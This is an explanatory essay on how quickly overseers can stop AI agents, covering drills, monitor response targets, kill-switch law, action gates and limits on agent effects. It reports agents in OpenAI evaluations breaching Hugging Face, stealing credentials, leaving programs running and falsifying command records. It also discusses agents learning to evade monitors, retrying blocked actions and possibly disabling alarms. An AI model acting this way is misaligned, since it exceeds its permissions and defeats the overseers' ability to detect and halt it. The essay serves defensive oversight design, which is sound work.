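To test what happens when an overseer is absent, the company pages someone who has agreed not to answer. Suppose the company must hold the agent's payments within 20 minutes of the alarm, and the automatic hold needs 2 minutes to take effect. The system could call a second person after 5 minutes and start the hold after 10, which would leave 8 minutes to spare. The drill passes only if the hold works without anyone's help.

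Some drills should take place on weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the agents entered Hugging Face on a Saturday. OpenAI's staff responded to those alerts, so the dates don't show that weekends caused the delays. But after the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The company should also run a drill without its usual tools. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with that kind of access might be able to switch off the alarm or block the stop order, so overseers need a second way to stop it that doesn't depend on the same systems.

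Hugging Face's responders ran into a different problem when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A drill with realistic attack records would reveal such a delay before an emergency.

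### OpenAI's new targets

In August 2026, OpenAI set out new rules for responding to a monitor that reads its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

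The second rule may matter more than the time limits. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, and the alert was real. The rule could still fail if false alarms are so common that staff get used to dismissing them.

If OpenAI had met both targets on 19 July, it would have paused the agents by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they had read the 956 secrets. But staff would have had to know which runs to pause, and they connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task, which should make it easier to pause everything that might be involved.

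A one-hour response is fast enough only if the warning comes early. On 11 July, agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35, received confidential data three minutes later, and had posted stolen credentials to the message board by 05:04. An alert triggered by the upload would have come too late for a one-hour response, but an alert when the agents first accessed the internet would have left more than three days to respond.

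The targets also don't limit how long detection can take, because the first 30 minutes begin when the monitor finds something rather than at the first detectable sign. For example, agents stole a key to OpenAI's own Artifactory on the morning of 13 July, and the alert came six days later. The targets also set no deadline for every program and credential to stop working. OpenAI is still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

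OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this claim after studying the attack in detail, and METR did not check it because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and fixes. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged over the same period.

Even if the claim is true, the page might not have prevented all the harm. If it had come only slightly more than a day before the breach, agents would already have taken over the Modal customer's application. The staff who received the page would also still have had to make a better decision than the one made on 27 June.

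An automatic check before each risky action wouldn't depend on that decision. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary tests, the reviewer it offers with its coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The July evaluations did not use that reviewer.

### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article sets no time limit, so if a payments agent takes 9 minutes to stop and its bank login works for another 25, the design might meet the wording and still fail to prevent a loss.

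The EU has postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even without the delay, the duty probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's July evaluations, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That gap is significant because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

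Information Age reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised developers that they should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It also reports that American lawmakers are pushing for a law requiring an AI kill switch. California's Senate Bill 1047, an earlier attempt, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the training and operation of models under the developer's control. This definition would have covered OpenAI's agents, but not the programs those agents left running on Hugging Face's servers.

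## Where the methods fail with open-ended behaviour

An agent that writes code, uses new tools and works with other agents can create things that its overseers never modelled, whereas a model of a braking car can cover nearly everything that affects a crash. For example, nobody expected the programs that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers, so nobody calculating the last safe moment to intervene would have included them.

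The methods rely on five assumptions: the monitor can observe the relevant state, the designers know every possible action, the failure set is complete, the system keeps behaving as it did when someone measured it, and the agent doesn't adapt to being watched. When one of these is wrong, the methods usually overestimate the time remaining, which is dangerous because overseers may intervene too late.

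The payments agent illustrates all five. As before, the company can afford six $10,000 payments a day, and staff have until 16:50 to start cancelling any that are wrong.

### State the monitor can't see

Suppose the agent has submitted five payments by noon and has written a program that will submit three more at 16:55. Someone has to delete the program before then, because afterwards there is no time to cancel the extra payments. But the monitor counts only the five payments in the bank's queue, so it detects no danger and sets no deadline.

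Missing information can also make the estimate of the time remaining too short. If the monitor has no record that staff have already cancelled two payments, it will raise the alarm too early. But a false alarm does much less harm than an $80,000 payment run.

If the monitor assumed the worst about everything it can't see, it would raise the alarm constantly for an agent that writes code, because such an agent could always have a hidden program that will empty the account. It is better to put the check at a point that every harmful effect has to pass. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses gates that allow or block each proposed action based on the record of effects they have already let through. A gate at the bank needs only a count of the payments it has accepted that day, regardless of which program submitted them.

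The gate works for money because money can leave only through the bank. A confidential record could leave by email, through a web form or in a shared file, so the gate would have to cover every route. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system may have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages.

### Actions nobody listed

If the company then connects the agent to an instant-payment service, the money for a wrong payment leaves within seconds. The calculated deadline for cancelling it is still 16:50, which overestimates the time staff have by most of a working day.

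An agent can take an unlimited number of different actions with one tool, so a complete list of tools wouldn't solve this problem. An email tool accepts any address and any text. A tool that runs code is broader still, since a single approved call can do anything the computer's connections and permissions allow.

The best way to handle open-ended behaviour is to refuse by default. The gate permits the calls it recognises and treats all others as irreversible until a person has classified them. For code, the company can list the servers, accounts and files a program is allowed to reach, which is much easier than listing what the program may do. Refusing by default underestimates the time left to intervene when a new tool is harmless, so the agent waits for approval it didn't need.

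The list of connections also has to be right. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, which looked harmless to allow.

### Harms missing from the failure set

The payments agent could keep the balance above $40,000 all day and still pay a fraudster who had copied a supplier's invoice. If the company hasn't included fraud in the failure set, the monitor will report that overseers have unlimited time to intervene, when the real deadline is 16:50.

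Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four ways to fill in the failure set. Designers can write rules that apply to everyone, and a model can supply common-sense dangers that nobody thought to write down. Users can state their own needs, such as a severe allergy, and the system can infer other needs from their behaviour. To support the common-sense approach, the paper offers what it calls anecdotal evidence, a few exchanges in which GPT-4 recognised that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous and found several hazards in instructions for making popcorn. A model that suggests extra harms may also suggest imaginary ones, and each harm added to the failure set shrinks the safe set.

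A limit on consequences helps even when the list of foreseen harms is incomplete. If a bank accepts no more than $60,000 of payments a day, an unforeseen kind of fraud can't cost more than $60,000 a day.

Blocking actions also can't prevent every kind of failure. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on industrial computers, traces runtime enforcement to Schneider's monitors, which stop a program when it breaks a rule. Such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that a system breaks at a definite moment. "No more than six payments a day" is a safety property, because the seventh payment breaks it. Ray gives a counterexample, the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back when no confirmation comes, but blocking the payment would obstruct an agent that was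 about to confirm.

Holding the payment until the confirmation arrives would enforce the rule, but only if the payment can wait. Otherwise, the company could set a deadline for the confirmation, such as an hour. A monitor could then detect a missing confirmation, but preventing the harm would still require a person or program to send it.

### Changes in behaviour

Suppose the company's records show that the agent submits at most one payment every half hour, and that stopping it also takes half an hour. Staff can then wait until after the fifth payment before they begin to stop it. Later, another agent starts sending it invoices in batches, and it submits four payments every half hour. Staff now need to begin after the second payment. If they still wait until after the fifth, the agent will stop after the ninth, with $10,000 left in the account.

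An estimate of the time remaining will be too short if the agent has since slowed down. Any estimate based on past runs, including ProbGuard's forecasts, needs rechecking when the model, its tools or the agents it works with change. A limit enforced by the bank's software is more reliable. If the bank accepts only one payment every half hour, that figure stays correct however the agent changes.

Safeguards also change how the agent behaves. Ray points out that an agent may propose something different after a gate blocks an action, so records made without blocking can't show how well the gate will work. Suppose a gate misses 5% of dangerous calls in a test on old records. If the agent can make up to ten attempts, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that one succeeds is about 40%. Ending the run after the second blocked attempt reduces it to about 10%. Repeated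 attempts are a realistic concern, because the industrial agent described earlier made more than twice as many unsafe attempts under stricter checks. A company should therefore test its gate with blocking switched on.

### An agent that adapts to its monitor

If the company trains its payments agent with a penalty for every alarm, the agent might learn to pay only correct invoices, or it might learn to make mistakes that the monitor misses. The number of alarms falls in both cases. In the second, warnings will come later than the company expects, or not at all, and the company will overestimate how long it has left to intervene. Something similar happened when Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent found a corner of the screen where their Blocker didn't detect danger.

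Statistical guarantees don't cover open-ended behaviour. Ray shows that calibrating a monitor on recorded violations can limit the share of future violations it misses, provided they resemble the recorded ones. An adaptive agent, or an attacker who controls some of the text the monitor reads, can break that condition. The designer then needs an extra margin for the largest change an attacker could make, and the size of that change may be unknown.

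The company can at least keep one monitor's results out of training, so that the agent can't learn from them. For the worst harms, it should rely on limits that don't require judging the agent's intentions. The bank's limit of six payments, for example, works equally well against mistakes and deliberate harm.

### Written reasoning as an early sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning, as OpenAI's does, might detect a dangerous plan before the first harmful call, while a gate can still block the call.

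The 2026 evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. In Mao and colleagues' certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol admitted that it had no replacement, and a monitor could have used that admission to hold the deletion. OpenAI claims that its monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, but this remains unchecked. But agents in Liu and colleagues' tests sometimes acted and then claimed they had not, and METR found that agents in the July intrusion had falsified the records of some commands.

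The last two findings concern reports and records, not reasoning, but they are a reason for caution about any text an agent produces about itself. Shi and DiFranzo warn about systems in which an agent writes the explanation used to justify its own action. Manheim and Homewood similarly treat a model's written reasoning as part of its own control mechanism, not as separate oversight.

An overseer most needs to know what share of harmful actions had no warning in the reasoning beforehand, and none of these figures measures that. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and false alarms are rare. If the reasoning contains a warning in 80% of the harmful runs, then a run with no warning has about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. If it contains one in only 20%, the chance is about 0.8%, which is little better than the 1% for all runs. Developers would have to measure this share again for every new model.

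Ray offers a theoretical reason to read an agent's reasoning anyway. The information available to monitors limits how well they can trade off missing dangerous actions against blocking harmless ones, and combining monitors that read the same information can't beat that limit. Adding information can improve the limit and never worsens it. However, the proof assumes that the safeguard doesn't influence the information. If developers penalise a model for worrying reasoning, they may teach it to write differently without changing how it acts. Overseers have good reason to pause an agent when its reasoning is worrying, but they shouldn't assume they have more time to intervene because its reasoning looks clean.

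### What the undecidability argument proves

A more sweeping objection is that predicting harm is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base this on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument about harm has three steps:

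1. Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program that does no harm while it runs, and add an instruction at the end that harms people. The combined program does harm exactly when the original program stops.
3. The procedure could then decide whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

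Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this kind of result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem can't in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so deciding such questions isn't necessarily impossible. The three-step proof doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, but it covers only procedures that must be right about every program.

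It is often easy to judge correctly whether a particular program is dangerous. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Cambridge research centre CSER, gives the example of a program that displays "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER replies that designers could build a machine that can't. That reply has become weaker since 2021, because coding agents are built to write and run new programs.

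Even so, the result no longer applies if a company limits the program's running time and memory. If a program can run for only ten minutes with a fixed amount of memory, the company can find out what it does by running it for ten minutes in an isolated copy of the system. This test delays the program's real actions, and it works only if the copy responds as the real system would.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a conservative monitor, which allows only what it can show to be safe and blocks everything else, including some harmless programs. It rules out a monitor that always gives an answer, never misses a harm and never blocks anything harmless. A company can still have the first two properties if it accepts that the monitor will block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that some small error rate is unavoidable in practice, but all the errors can be of this kind.

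Reachability analysis is conservative because it assumes the agent may do anything within its limits, instead of predicting what the agent's program will do.

Written rules can raise the same difficulty. Ray shows that if a policy may use two counters that go down as well as up, no procedure can always tell whether the policy is trivial, for example because it never blocks anything. The question can be answered for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up, which includes spending caps. The payments company could stay within that class by counting every submitted payment and never subtracting cancelled ones. An agent that submitted three payments and cancelled them could then make only three more that day.

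### When almost nothing counts as safe

Assuming the worst about a capable agent may leave no safe states. Suppose again that stopping the payments agent takes half an hour and that staff can't cancel its payments.

| Most payments the agent could submit in half an hour | Latest point at which staff can start stopping it |
|---|---|
| 1 | After the fifth payment |
| 4 | After the second payment |
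| 6 | Before the first payment |
| 7 or more | Never in time |

An agent that fills in a web form for each payment might make four payments before an overseer responds. If it can write a script that submits one a second, it could make seven before anyone has finished reading the alert. The delay-adjusted safe set is then empty, so even the state at the start of the day, with $100,000 in the account, is outside it.

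The calculation is correct, but it doesn't help staff decide when to intervene, because it implies stopping the agent before it starts. A worst-case analysis would also rate a more capable model as more dangerous than its predecessor because it can do more, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Engineers avoid this problem for cars by assuming that other drivers behave within reasonable limits, which they can base on long experience of how people drive. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month. If its developers guess the limits from a few weeks of tests, they are again assuming that its behaviour won't change.

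Statistical guarantees can lead to the same problem. Ray notes that a monitor may be able to meet a guarantee about missed violations only by blocking everything. Suppose the company wants to miss no more than 1% of violations. Short of blocking everything, the lowest threshold its records can support is the lowest danger score among past violations, and a new violation gets through only if it scores below that. The chance of this is 1% with 99 recorded violations but nearly 5% with 20, so with 20 the company can't promise 1% without blocking everything. It will hopefully never have 99 examples of the most serious harms, so it couldn't make that promise for them either.

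### Safety filters for people and AI together

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that control theory and AI research can each supply what the other lacks. Control engineers know how to analyse a feedback loop, in which each action affects what happens next, but their models of people are crude and usually too pessimistic. AI models trained on internet data capture human behaviour in much more detail, but developers mostly judge their outputs one at a time, even though the safety of a chatbot's advice depends on what the person then does with it.

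One approach treats safety as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who chooses the person's behaviour. The opponent can choose the worst behaviour from a set of plausible actions, and designers decide how wide that set is. For example, if a chatbot is helping a child to cook and the child might do anything, the chatbot can safely say almost nothing about cooking. If the designers assume the child won't knowingly do something harmful, the chatbot can help, but it must still warn a child who may not know that metal is dangerous in a microwave.

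A safety filter then lets the AI follow its usual policy as long as a fallback could still prevent failure after the next action. According to a theorem by Bajcsy and Fisac, if the monitor classifies the starting situation as safe under the fallback, and people stay within the assumed limits, the filtered system never enters a state that it classifies as a failure. The theorem holds for any usual policy and any fallback, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. A weak fallback makes the filter intervene more often.

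The guarantee covers only outcomes that the AI "classifies as a failure", based on its own representation of the situation. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of an offensive remark. If the AI's representation omits such a harm, the filter will never intervene to prevent it, and the estimated time remaining will be too long.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future because the filter's components are learned, and such assurances may not protect against very rare catastrophes. Nobody yet knows how to make a learned model of people pessimistic enough without making it useless. Someone could also manipulate people by predicting their long-term reactions. Bajcsy and Fisac hope to reduce that risk by having the filter treat all plausible reactions alike, without estimating which is most likely. They also want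 security that stops unauthorised people from removing the filter, backed by standards and regulation.

They expect the assurances to improve as models become more capable. The monitor's predictions could plausibly improve, but the agent inside the filter will also be able to do more, so the monitor will have more to predict.

The most practical objection is that many agents' tasks lack the realistic simulators and reliable outcome labels that training requires. This also limits the guardrail built by Pandya, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues. A simulator can show a crash immediately, but the harm from bad financial advice may take years to appear, and a simulated customer may not react as a real one would. Test copies of a company's own software solve part of the problem. For example, the company can let an agent make mistakes with a test bank account and check the balance afterwards, but it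 can't copy its customers in the same way.

### Restricting the agent until analysis works

The main remedy is to restrict the agent to a range of actions small enough to analyse. Manheim and Homewood explain that control theory requires a known system and enough feedback from it, and that designing controls is impossible if the context keeps changing or the scope of action is unlimited. Aviation already applies such limits by specifying the altitudes, speeds and weather conditions in which pilots may use automatic flight guidance.

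Each restriction on the payments agent makes some calculation possible and takes away something useful.

| Restriction | What the company can then rely on | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The bank accepts only approved suppliers | Money can't go to a stranger | New suppliers wait for a person |
| The bank accepts six payments a day | The balance stays at $40,000 or more if nothing else draws on the account | A seventh payment waits until tomorrow, even if more money has arrived |
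| The bank accepts one payment every half hour | Staff who need half an hour can wait until after the fifth | Six payments take two and a half hours |
| The agent can't run code or schedule jobs | No hidden program will submit payments later | The agent can't automate repetitive work |
| The agent can't contact other agents | Its work arrives only through channels that staff know | It can't settle a query with a supplier's agent |

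Limits on speed are especially valuable where losses build up quickly. Fox recalls that a faulty trading program cost the Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes. If the losses mounted steadily, an overseer who took 31 minutes to respond would have stopped the program after it had lost about $317 million. A cap on orders per minute would have reduced that loss in proportion, but it would also have slowed legitimate trading.

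Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness more on longer tasks. For example, if they randomly block 2% of the legitimate actions an agent needs, a longer task is more likely to include at least one blocked action.

| Actions in the task | Tasks with at least one legitimate action blocked |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

A restriction that hardly affects short tasks can therefore interrupt nearly every long one, and long unsupervised runs are the main attraction of recent agents. Blocks tend to cluster, so the real share of interrupted tasks may be lower. A company could estimate it by checking a month of past work for legitimate actions that its restrictions would have blocked. But a blocked agent may find another permitted route or give up, so the company also needs a trial with the restrictions in force.

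The company can avoid much of the loss by restricting the agent's effects instead of its work. The agent can write and run any code inside an isolated system, using copies of the invoices, and produce a list of proposed payments. Only that list leaves the system, through a gate that checks the suppliers and the total. The gate is easy to analyse, and the agent keeps most of its freedom.

This arrangement suits payments because everything the company needs from the agent fits on a short list. It suits a coding agent less well because the program that leaves the isolated system can do new things once it is running. It is hardest to apply to an agent that repairs failing servers at night, because that agent is useful for making changes nobody listed beforehand. The company can still limit how many servers the agent may change before someone checks the result. If a mistake on even one server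 would be unacceptable, the agent has to wait for a person, and the repair will take longer.
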